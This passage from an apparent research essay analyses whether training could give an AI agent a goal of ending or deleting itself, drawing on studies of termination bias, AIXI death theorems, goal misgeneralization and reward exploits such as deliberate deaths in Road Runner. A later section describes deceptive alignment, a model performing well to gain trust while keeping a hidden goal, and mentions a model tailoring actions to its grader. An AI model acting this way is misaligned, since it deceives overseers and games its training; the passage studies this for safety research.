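Nobody seems to have measured how often anything like this happens. Pu and colleagues did not count the episodes they excluded. They say a natural check would be to retrain with every excluded episode scored as a failure, but they did not do this. Scoring crashes at 0 would remove the advantage in the example, and scoring them at −0.2 would make crashing worse than failing.

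At least one system discards some failures that the agent itself causes. In *EmbodyAgent* (2026), when a failed episode exceeds a million tokens (words or pieces of words), the software rejects it, runs a replacement and recomputes the group's average. If an agent is caught in a loop of errors, the software instead ends the episode early but keeps the score, which is lower than that of an honest attempt. On the calculation above, the agent is penalized less for a very long failure than for a brief one.

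Replacing lost episodes doesn't change the direction of the push. If the software reruns the agent until it gets an episode without a stop, each recorded episode contributes $-p(C-b)$ on average, which is $1/(1-p)$ times the earlier value. ROLL Flash, the training system that *Part II* (2025) describes, starts more episodes than it needs and stops collecting once it has enough, so a few that never finish make little difference. *GLM-5* fills gaps by repeating surviving episodes if more than half of the group survives, and otherwise drops the group. A policy that crashed most of the time on some task would then get hardly any updates from that task, so its tendency to crash there would persist unless training on other tasks changed it.

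Missing records cause a different problem for methods that learn values. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) studied agents that people sometimes interrupt, and proposed removing the interrupted steps from the record so that the agents wouldn't learn to avoid interruption. They proved that this works under certain conditions, one of which is that every action keeps appearing in the remaining record. Self-deletion would fail that condition if it always erased its own record. The paper's main example of a learning method is Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for each action in each situation and updates an estimate only when it receives a record of that action. The estimate for deletion would therefore never change. If it started at 5 and the agent learned that continuing brings a return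 of 1, the agent would go on preferring deletion indefinitely.

### What each kind of deletion leaves behind

When an agent ends only its episode, the learner and the record both remain intact, and the reward function determines the score for stopping.

Killing the running process is more disruptive, but training systems are built to handle processes that die. In *GLM-5*, the servers that run the model send regular signals that they are working, and the software removes any server that fails and sends its work to another. Zhou and colleagues timed a conventional recovery for a model with 32 billion parameters. It took about 30 seconds to detect the failure, 38.5 seconds to rebuild the program and tens of seconds to regenerate the interrupted text. Their own system keeps a spare process ready, which takes over within a second and reconstructs the model's working state from the logged text.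 An agent that killed its process in such a system might resume in the middle of the same episode. The learner would be unharmed, but whether the act got a score would depend on whether the software attributed the failure to the agent or to the hardware.

If the agent destroyed an actor's copy of the current parameters, the learner would replace it at the next synchronisation. If the agent destroyed the learner's copy, the developers would restore the latest checkpoint and lose every update made since then, including any that had made deletion more likely. The deletion itself would produce no update unless a record of it survived and someone fed it back into training. Without that update, the restored policy would be as likely to delete itself as it was when the checkpoint was saved.

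Restoring a checkpoint can still favour policies that don't delete themselves, even if no update penalises deletion. Suppose that training from a certain checkpoint can go in two equally likely directions. In one, the agent has an 80 percent chance of destroying the parameters before the next checkpoint, and in the other, a 20 percent chance. Each time the agent destroys them, the developers restart from the same checkpoint, and the two directions are again equally likely. The parameters that reach the next checkpoint will come from the safer direction 80 percent of the time.

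If the agent destroys every copy of itself, including the checkpoints, the training run ends. The commenter was right that nothing can then reinforce the deletion, though nothing can penalise it either. A record of the deletion might survive on another machine, but there would be no parameters left to update. To reinforce this kind of deletion, developers would have to stage it, for example with dummy copies in a simulation.

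### Selection among whole runs

The commenter's argument is strongest when applied to whole training runs. If a model deletes every copy of itself during training, its developers have nothing to release and would start again, probably with different settings. Every model in use therefore comes from a run in which this didn't happen. This process selects against self-deletion even without a reward for survival or any update against deletion.

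Experiments provide some evidence that selection of this kind can shape behaviour. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method of training many networks side by side and replacing the parameters of weak performers with copies from strong ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, added this to ordinary training, replacing the worst 20 percent of learners with copies of the best 20 percent. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next round. Ordinary training adjusts only for the current error and didn't produce this behaviour, but adding selection among learners could produce it at high rates. Similarly, no single update reflects the loss of a whole run.

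Laboratories train far fewer large models than Krueger and colleagues trained toy ones, so they have fewer runs to select among. But a run ends if the agent erases all copies of itself in any episode. The main training run of Pu and colleagues had 259,200 episodes. If the agent had been able to erase all copies in every episode, and had done so with a probability of one in 10,000, the run would have had less than one chance in a hundred billion of finishing. With a probability of one in a million, it would have had a 77 percent chance. Selection among runs is therefore very effective against an agent that often deletes itself during training, but weak against one that rarely does.

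These figures assume that the agent has a chance to delete itself. An agent whose sandbox offers no route to the checkpoints will get through training even if it would have used one to delete them, so the filter doesn't remove dispositions that training never triggers. If even one checkpoint survives, the developers can decide whether to abandon the run. *AI Control idea* proposes an AI with deletion as its main objective, and a developer who wanted such an AI would have a reason to restore that checkpoint and keep training it.

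## When stopping scores higher than going on

If the record of a program deleting itself reaches the learner, whether the act scores badly depends on the reward the agent would have received by continuing. The forum commenter assumed that it must score badly, but ending an episode also ends its penalties, so stopping sometimes brings the highest return available. In several experiments, agents have learned to stop, or to get themselves killed, for this reason.

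### What the end of an episode is worth

An episode ends in a terminal state, also called an absorbing state, where the reward is zero at every later step. This zero is a convention, but it affects what agents learn because zero is higher than any negative number. If stopping itself carries no reward or penalty, an agent scores higher by stopping whenever the remaining rewards would add up to less than zero.

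An example with invented numbers shows how easily this can happen. A robot in a simulated corridor loses 0.1 for every step and gains 1 for reaching an exit $n$ steps away. It can also crash on purpose, which loses 1 and ends the episode at once. Without discounting, walking to the exit returns $1 - 0.1n$ and crashing returns −1, so the two are equal when $n$ is 20. The designer presumably meant the step penalty to make the robot hurry and the crash penalty to make it careful, but together they make crashing score higher whenever the exit is more than 20 steps away.

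Suppose the designer notices the crashes and adds 0.2 to the reward for every step, so that each step now gives a reward of 0.1. Suppose also that the episode ends after 100 steps unless something ends it sooner.

| What the robot does | Return at −0.1 per step | Return at +0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Walks 10 steps to the exit | 0 | 2 |
| Walks 25 steps to the exit | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Crashes at once | −1 | −1 |
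| Lingers for 100 steps | −10 | 10 |

Crashing now scores lowest, but idling throughout scores higher than walking straight to the exit unless the exit is more than 90 steps away. The best plan is to idle and then reach the exit on the last permitted step, which returns 11.

Discounting can remove the incentive to crash because it reduces the weight of distant penalties. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties for walking never total more than 1, however long the corridor. Walking to the exit returns $2 \times 0.9^n - 1$, which is always above −1, so the robot never gains by crashing. With a factor of 0.99, which is closer to common practice, crashing scores higher from 20 steps on, much as it does without discounting.

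Textbook exercises with a small grid world from Russell and Norvig illustrate a similar point. According to the course page *Grid-world ad Russell*, the run ends when the agent reaches a square marked +1 or −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise at right angles to it. Lecturers vary the penalty for each step and ask for the best policy. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) groups the answers under headings such as "When life is unpleasant" and "When life is painful". If moves always succeeded and the +1 exit were three moves farther away than the −1 exit, the agent would score higher by taking the −1 exit once the penalty exceeded two-thirds of a point per step. The three extra steps would then lose it more than the 2 points that separate the exits. These policies are calculated, so they show what the highest score requires but not whether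 a given learner would find it.

### Why a constant matters

Adding the same number to every reward preserves the rewards' order, but it can change which policy is best if the agent's choices affect episode length. Adding $c$ to each reward changes the return of an episode of $L$ steps by $cL$, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative constant favours short ones. If all episodes have the same length $T$, every return changes by $cT$ and the best policy stays the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best.

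Adding a constant to the reward at each step can change whether stopping scores higher than going on, because an agent that stops receives the constant fewer times. The baseline in the policy-gradient rule does not have this effect when every episode is recorded, because it does not depend on what the agent does.

The designer of the corridor could avoid the problem by giving the extra 0.2 for unused steps as well. Every episode would then gain 20 points. Crashing would return 19, walking 25 steps would return 18.5 and lingering would return 10. This is the original order, so crashing would still score highest. To change that, the designer would have to lower the return from crashing relative to walking, for example by raising the crash penalty.

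### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out the same dependence on the sign of the reward for ideal agents that live a single life instead of repeated episodes. They mainly study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of a generally intelligent agent. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives a percept (an observation together with a reward). It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as percepts arrive, and always picks the action with the highest expected total discounted reward. No computer could run it, because the calculation never finishes.

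The environments that AIXI considers have an odd feature. The probabilities they give to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an incomplete assignment a semimeasure. AIXI has to allow them because some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance. Martin and colleagues proposed to read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. For a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

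$$L_\mu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e \mu(e \mid h, a),$$

where $\mu(e \mid h, a)$ is the probability of percept $e$ in environment $\mu$. If there are two possible percepts, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the chance of death is 0.1. The reading fits the formalism, in which an agent is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has nothing to work on, and the agent never acts again.

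A more familiar way to model death is an absorbing state in which the agent receives one special percept forever. Martin and colleagues proved that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this model is equivalent to the missing-probability model if the death state's reward is zero. They convert the missing-probability model into the absorbing-state model by assigning the missing probability to the special percept. This adds a term to the expected total reward for each way of being dead at each later time, but each term is multiplied by the death reward and so equals zero, which leaves every policy with the same value in both models. An agent whose model contains missing probability therefore behaves as if death had zero reward, even though nobody specified that reward.

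Martin and colleagues also considered AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment from the start. They assumed that it always has at least one action whose value isn't zero, since otherwise it would have nothing to decide. If no reward is ever negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, because death is worth zero and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive is worth less than zero, so AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward turns a range of 0 to 1 into a range of −1 to 0, which changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. As with the constant in the corridor example, this happens because the implicit reward for death stays at zero while all the other rewards shift.

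These two theorems cover only certain death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which death is a risk. At every step the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a perilous one with a reward of 2 but a one-in-two chance of death before the agent receives it. Rewards count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Non-negative rewards don't guarantee caution, however. If the perilous action had a reward of 4, always taking it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would take the risk. Reversing the signs of the original rewards makes the safe policy worth −1 and the perilous one −2/3. The agent then chooses the perilous action, despite its larger penalty per step, because death will probably end the penalties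 soon.

### An agent that survives grows surer that it is safe

AIXI itself does not know its environment, and Martin and colleagues found that its beliefs about death are predictably wrong. Suppose the true environment is risky. AIXI also considers a safe twin of that environment, which has the same percepts in the same proportions but with the probabilities scaled up to add to 1. Whenever AIXI survives a step that could have killed it, the safe twin assigned a higher probability to the resulting percept than the true environment did. AIXI's belief therefore shifts from the risky environment to the safe twin and never shifts back.

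For example, an agent might consider only these two environments and start out finding them equally likely. In the risky one, each step kills it with probability 0.1. After surviving 20 steps there, it gives the risky environment a probability of about 11 percent and estimates the danger of the next step at about 1 percent. The real danger is still 10 percent, and only about twelve of a hundred such agents would have survived this long. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its own chance of dying, along the course of action it actually follows, goes to zero whatever the true chance is.

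AIXI can continue to believe that something could kill it. If one action is perfectly safe and another is jumping off a cliff, an agent with positive rewards never jumps. Its experience is therefore the same whether the cliff is deadly or harmless, and it could get evidence that the cliff is harmless only by jumping and surviving.

This result is probably the best formal version of "but then it's gone". The only event that could strengthen AIXI's belief in the risky environment is its own death, which it can't learn from. But AIXI does its own learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner outlives the agent and can process a record of the fatal step, so it is in a position like AIXI's only if fatal episodes are missing from the record. The theorem also covers only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences, so an AIXI with negative rewards would still prefer death. If its attempts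 to die kept failing, it would presumably come to expect those particular actions to fail.

### How far the theorems reach

Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently from the incomputable ones they studied. The most important idealisation is that AIXI and AIμ maximise expected reward by definition, so the theorems only describe what a perfect reward maximiser would do about death. They can't help settle Turner's dispute with his critics, which was about whether training produces agents that care about reward at all. A network trained by policy gradients might learn a habit of stopping, or might not, depending on which actions it tried and how they scored.

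AIμ also knows its environment perfectly, including which actions are fatal. Both agents are separate from the environment they act on, and death means only that they receive no more percepts. They have no hardware to destroy or parameters to restore, so the distinction between killing a process and erasing every copy doesn't apply to them.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. A program that stops producing predictions may just be a poor predictor, and they know of no strong argument that such programs tend to stop when the agent is about to die. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. An agent could then consider every way of assigning that probability and judge each policy by how well it does under the assignment that is worst for it.

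If rewards are non-negative and include zero, the worst case is zero for ever, and this cautious agent values its policies exactly as if the gap were death. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst case is −1 for ever, so the agent would avoid the gap, whereas Martin and colleagues' agent would seek it. In the small example with the perilous action, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst case after a gap is 1 for ever, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3 instead of 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. The theorem about seeking death thus depends on treating the end as an outcome worth exactly zero. That is a disputable reading of AIXI's mathematics, but most training software does treat the end this way, adding nothing to the return once an episode is over.

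### Agents that learned to end an episode or prolong it

Some of the clearest evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a given reward function. In a popular family of methods, a second network, called the discriminator, scores how closely each step resembles the expert's. The score $D$ is between 0 and 1, and is higher for more expert-like steps. It is then converted into a reward, commonly either $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, or $\log D$, which is never positive. Both give a higher reward to a more expert-like step, but the difference in sign can change what the agent learns.

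In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed that they don't, because both implicitly assign zero reward to the end of the episode. With the positive reward, the agent gains by keeping the episode going. In a small example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An agent could instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the trip before finishing. The expert never goes back, so the discriminator gives that step almost no reward, but the agent collects the reward for the first step twice. With the rewards Kostrikov and colleagues derive and a discount factor of 0.99, the detour returns about 1.06, compared with about 0.77 for the expert's route.

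They tested how much an agent could learn from the sign of the reward alone. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot that gets a bonus for every step it survives, they replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5. Every step then gave the same positive reward, and the agent saw no demonstrations. It still reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. The arm failed completely with the positive reward, even with 600 human demonstrations.

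Negative rewards have the opposite effect. A third conversion, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes a beginner from an expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then often learn to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this "termination bias" and the opposite tendency "survival bias". In its experiments, agents trained with $\log D$ failed to learn the task when an episode could end in several ways.

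Kostrikov and colleagues propose dropping the implicit zero. They extend each recorded episode with an absorbing state and have the discriminator score that too, so the learned reward reflects whether the expert would have ended up there. If the learned reward for the absorbing state is $r_a$, the end of the episode is worth an extra $\gamma r_a/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction multiplies $r_a$ by 99, so a penalty of only 0.01 for each step after the end adds up to almost a full point. With this change, the robot arm learned quickly. However, *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that developers have to modify each environment to add the extra states. The 2020 paper on termination bias also objects that the method doesn't handle tasks that can end in several ways, only some of which count as success. This matters for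 self-termination because an agent may be able to end its episode either by finishing the task or by crashing.

An agent can also learn to die when dying leads to more reward. In Road Runner, an Atari game, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had seen agents discover. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment on Level 1. It loses a life but repeats part of the level, where it earns more than it would on Level 2, which takes agents a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum that no human player would be stuck in. A policy that played Level 2 well would presumably score more, but the agent would first have to play Level 2 badly and score less, and small updates don't take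 it through policies that score worse.

When the agent dies in Road Runner, it loses one life and play continues, so this is the mildest kind of self-termination, milder even than ending an episode. The timing of the death also suggests that the agent did not learn to seek death for its own sake, since it could then have run into the coyote straight away.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a penalty for dying on Level 1. The penalty was 15,000 points larger than the best score an agent could otherwise achieve, so a deliberate death could never improve its total. The agents died much less often, but the deaths never seemed to stop, and at unpredictable times an agent got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly. In Pong, another Atari game, the researchers penalised agents for moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen and traced similar relapses to forgetting.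 After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move still drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. Once an agent stops making a mistake, it no longer generates the episodes from which it learned to avoid it. The commenter's argument depends on selection against an act keeping that act out of the agent's behaviour, but here even an enormous penalty did so only most of the time.

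### A language-capable model that stopped too soon

*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in a much larger network. The team trained BAGEL, a model that reads and generates images, to correct its own pictures. The model draws a picture to match a request, inspects it, writes down what is wrong, and then either draws a revised version or signals that it is done. It can revise up to three times. During training, a separate program scores every picture on how well it matches the request.

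In the main version of the training, declaring a wrong picture done lowers the model's score by 0.5, and declaring a correct one done adds nothing beyond the score for the picture itself. On these terms alone, the model has no reason to stop until it is certain the picture is correct. For comparison, Fan and colleagues trained a second version with the same starting model, requests and number of updates (500), but added a bonus for stopping on a correct picture and a penalty of 0.5 for editing one. By their calculation, this lowered the confidence at which stopping breaks even from 100 percent to 50 percent, so the model gained by stopping if it judged its picture even slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

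Fan and colleagues rewarded the model for stopping correctly, but this also made it stop too early more often. It had declared the picture done in 112 of the 116 cases where its final picture was wrong. Accuracy fell from 82 to 79 percent because the model gave up on pictures it could still have repaired. The comparison is a single pair of runs, so the size of the drop may be partly due to chance, but the number of premature stops leaves little doubt that the effect was negative.

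The model ended only its work on one request, using an output the designers had provided for that purpose, and it ran as before on the next request. The case is therefore good evidence that training reinforces stopping when stopping scores well, but poor evidence about anything more drastic.

### Ending as a means

The commenter's second premise, that successful self-deletion scores badly or gets no score, therefore holds for some reward functions and fails for others. A designer can accidentally switch from one kind to the other by adding a step penalty, recentring the reward or giving a bonus for finishing. Agents readily learn to end an episode, or to die within one, when that brings a higher return.

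These systems did not necessarily have their own end as a goal. The simplest explanation for the Road Runner agent's behavior is that it learned a high-scoring sequence of moves, one of which happens to kill it. Fan and colleagues' model learned when to produce a particular output. Both could have learned these things without representing their own end.

AIμ comes closer to having such a goal, since with negative rewards it would find and take any action certain to kill it, in any environment. Yet as Martin and colleagues note, it needs no explicit representation of death to do this. It adds up expected rewards, and the fatal action has the highest total. If someone raised all its rewards above zero, it would avoid the same action just as reliably. An agent that wanted to be shut down as an end in itself would accept a lower score to make that happen. In all the cases above, stopping also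 gave the higher score, so none of them could have revealed such a preference.

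## Goals that training never puts to the test

The learner works only from a record of actions and scores. If an agent would give up reward to end itself but never has the chance during training, its record may look exactly like that of an agent with no such wish. In that case, training cannot select against the wish, so the last premise of the commenter's argument, that a system does not acquire what training selects against, does not rule it out.

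### One record, many goals

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well on everything in training but make the network behave differently elsewhere. Which setting training arrives at depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its learning method to favor some solutions over others. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though its feedback in training was correct.

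Under one definition, a system has a task as its goal if its behaviour can be interpreted as doing that task well, whether or not the system represents the task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy must represent possible outcomes and plan towards the ones it favours. The argument about self-deletion needs a sense of "goal" close to this stricter one.

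The best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), uses CoinRun, the video game that Ringer took as an example. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. As *Models Don't Get Reward* points out, the training had selected equally for moving towards the coin and for always moving right.

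An agent's success rate alone may not reveal whether it learned the intended goal. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50 percent. A plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that the trained agent was only better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, since it ran past coins it could have collected.

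Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, but the critic (the system's value function) gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The same training run, with a single reward, had produced a policy that headed right and a critic that assigned high value to reaching the wall, and neither had learned to track the coin.

There are also early examples with language models. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" This was prompting rather than reinforcement learning, and Gopher is a very old model by now, but the ambiguity is the same. The ten dialogues were consistent both with asking only for missing numbers and with always asking something.

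### An act that was never available

In the simplest case, the agent cannot delete itself during training. No episode contains a deletion, so no update directly encourages or discourages one. This explains why training might leave a wish for deletion in place, but not where the wish would come from.

A policy produces some action even in situations it has never encountered, using parameters that training adjusted for other purposes. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. When the researchers let the agent run for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters and no longer needed them, and it got fewer apples than agents trained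 on long episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, switched to apples as intended.

Suppose developers train an agent to clean up after its work by stopping leftover processes and erasing temporary files. The first time it has access to its own process or parameter file, it might treat that as a leftover too. Training would not have selected against this because the situation never came up. The agent would be terminating itself without having that as a goal, since it would only be trying to tidy up and might not represent the file as itself at all.

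This case assumes little, and what it assumes is usually true. Hardly any developer lets an agent erase every copy of itself in training, so real training provides almost no direct evidence of what an agent would do with that power. There is also good evidence that, in untested situations, agents competently do things their developers didn't intend, but none of it points to self-deletion in particular.

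### A maze that gains a stop button

A stronger case arises when finishing the task and ending the episode always happen together. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes where reaching a goal object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other step gave −0.1. Of two agents trained this way, one might learn to reach the object and the other to end the episode as soon as possible.

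In training, both agents take the shortest path to the object, because nothing else ends the episode quickly. If the object is 8 steps away, each scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Waiting for the 200-step time limit would also end the episode but would score −20, so training selects against an agent whose goal is only to end the episode eventually. The two agents act and score the same in every such maze, so more training on the same kind of maze would not favor either one.

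Now someone adds a stop button three steps from the start. Pressing it ends the episode and earns nothing. The agent that wants the object walks past the button and scores 0.3, while the agent that wants the episode to end presses it and scores −0.3. Their scores differ for the first time, but if training is over, the difference won't be used to update either agent.

Suppose instead that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes had contained a button like this. The agent that wants to end would score 0.6 less in those mazes, so its average would fall by $0.6\alpha$. With buttons in one maze out of a hundred, the difference is 0.006, which training could easily fail to correct. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals require different behavior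 in only 1 percent of training levels, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still be within 0.01 of the best possible average. Training that stops once a policy is nearly optimal may therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

In one of their experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to stop heading for the corner only if the cheese lay elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of levels. The threshold was about the same in a second environment and 1 percent in a third. Langosco's team had found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels fixed most of the problem in CoinRun.

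So a designer who thinks of the stop button can deal with it fairly easily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, and train on those more often. In the mazes with the cheese in the corner, every version they tested prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal when only 1 percent of levels distinguished it from the intended one. But these methods can only find levels that the level-making software can produce, so they can't find a stop button if the software can't produce one.

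It is much less clear whether any trained agent has learned to want an episode to end. In CoinRun's training levels, the agent reached the coin, the wall and the right-hand end of the level just as the episode ended, so an agent that wanted the episode to end could have behaved the same way. When the coin was moved, however, the agent ran past it, although touching it would presumably still have ended the episode. Either the agent did not want the episode to end, or it had not learned that touching the coin would end it.

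Brown and Young's maze experiment bears on this a little more directly. After training, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, either of which ended the episode, and recorded which one it reached first in each of 100 episodes. They did this for all 276 pairs of objects. An agent whose only goal was to end the episode should have gone to the nearer object whatever it looked like, so over many random mazes it should not have reliably favored either one. But when the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back, so the agents' choices evidently depended on what the objects looked like.

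That is some evidence against a pure wish to end, but not a clean test, because an agent that had met only red crosses could not have known that a blue ring would also end the episode. Neither study gave its agents a separate way to stop, such as a button. A proper test needs an agent that already knows what the button does but has never been rewarded or penalized for pressing it. That is hard to arrange with a maze network but easier with a language model, because a sentence can explain the button to it.

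Such a goal is also more plausible in a language model than in a maze network. A maze network receives pictures of the maze, and none of them shows that the episode is over, so it has little from which to learn the idea of an ending. A language model may have learned about episodes, processes and shutdown from text before reinforcement learning begins. Even then, the goal that training would have left open is to end the episode. The agent would have to extend that goal to want its process stopped or every copy erased.

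### Doing the work in order to be deleted

A goal can also survive because it produces high scores. Suppose a model already wants every copy of itself deleted, can't do this itself, and expects its developers to delete it once its project succeeds. It then has a reason to work hard, so its episodes score well, and the updates strengthen whatever led to those scores, including the wish to be deleted. The commenter's third premise fails here too, because training selects for the goal. Some proposals would set this up deliberately, by offering the model shutdown in return for useful work.

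Ngo and colleagues describe the mechanism for unwanted goals in general and call it deceptive alignment. In their illustration, a policy that plans only for the immediate step acts on its own goal and scores badly, and training changes it until it does what the designers reward. A policy that plans further ahead starts out doing what the designers reward. It predicts that high scores will lead people to trust and deploy it and will make training less likely to alter its goal, so it keeps the goal and acts on it later.

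A wish for deletion doesn't fit this pattern well. Developers often discard models that turn out badly, so a model that wanted deletion and expected this would have a reason to fail, and training would then select against the wish. The mechanism works only if the model believes that success leads to deletion and failure doesn't. The model must also count every copy as itself. If it thought it ended when its current parameters were overwritten, it would get its wish at the next update, however well or badly it had performed.

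This requires the model to plan beyond the episode, understand its own training, hold the right beliefs about its developers, and want deletion to begin with, which is a lot to assume. Training then preserves the goal without having created it, and would preserve any other distant goal equally well. Ngo and colleagues wrote a position paper, not a report of an experiment. The o3 experiments described earlier support only one part of this account, since they show a model fitting its actions to its beliefs about its grader.

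### Tendencies learned from text

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns from human writing, which includes accounts of people who end their own lives and stories about machines that ask to be switched off. It may well include the forum proposal for a self-deleting AGI. The model could pick up a tendency to try to get itself shut down or deleted in certain circumstances, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming might not change that tendency.

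In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves as an AI. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the text about AI systems in the training data. They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one acceptable choice and one tempting but unacceptable choice, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. On the main set of questions, the model trained on ordinary web text made the unacceptable choice 45 percent of the time. With most text about AI filtered out, the rate was 31 percent. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly 1 percent of the total, lowered the rate to 9 percent, while adding the same amount of text about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51 percent.

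The researchers then gave all the models the same further training to act as assistants. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 percent of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Yet the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added such stories only late in the first phase, the harm lasted. So text can leave a tendency that survives later training, but the direction of that tendency afterwards is not easy to predict.

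This is better evidence of where a wish for deletion might come from than any of the other cases has, but it is still indirect. The scenarios tested whether a model would avoid shutdown, not whether it would seek it. The later training used example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, without the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that large developers now use. And a model's choice between two written options is far from showing that it would pursue a goal across varied circumstances.

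### Whether unused tendencies fade

The commenter could reply that a tendency that never helps with anything will fade, whatever its source. The Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers suggested something similar about idle reasoning. But research on forgetting gives some reason to doubt that such tendencies fade.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a small language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then checked how well they still did on unrelated tests. Copies trained by reinforcement learning improved about as much on the new task as copies trained to imitate supplied answers. The imitation-trained copies got clearly worse on the unrelated tests, while the scores of the reinforcement-trained copies hardly changed. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether the answer was right, with no penalty for drifting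 from the original model.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's milder forgetting to the policy-gradient rule, which shifts probability among things the model was already fairly likely to do. Many policies may solve the new task, and this procedure tends to find one close to the original. To check that closeness mattered, they built a toy task in which they could calculate the set of correct labels nearest to the original model's habits. Training a model to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and likewise attributes this to training on the model's own outputs.

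Both studies measured abilities, and a goal might behave differently. They also used small models and single tasks, whereas o3 went through long, varied training that did change how it reasoned about its graders. Still, if the policy changes only as much as the new task requires, there is no obvious reason for it to lose a tendency that the task never involves.

The mazes provide evidence about preferences as well as abilities. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents to reach one object, and then to reach a different one in mazes that contained no other objects. Afterwards, the agents still tended to pursue objects that shared a colour or shape with the first object, although that preference had brought no reward for three million steps.

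They account for this with a simple model in which each colour and shape has a value to the agent, and the values of an object's features add up to the value of the object. If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, training on a goal changes the list of values $w$ to

$$w' = w + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

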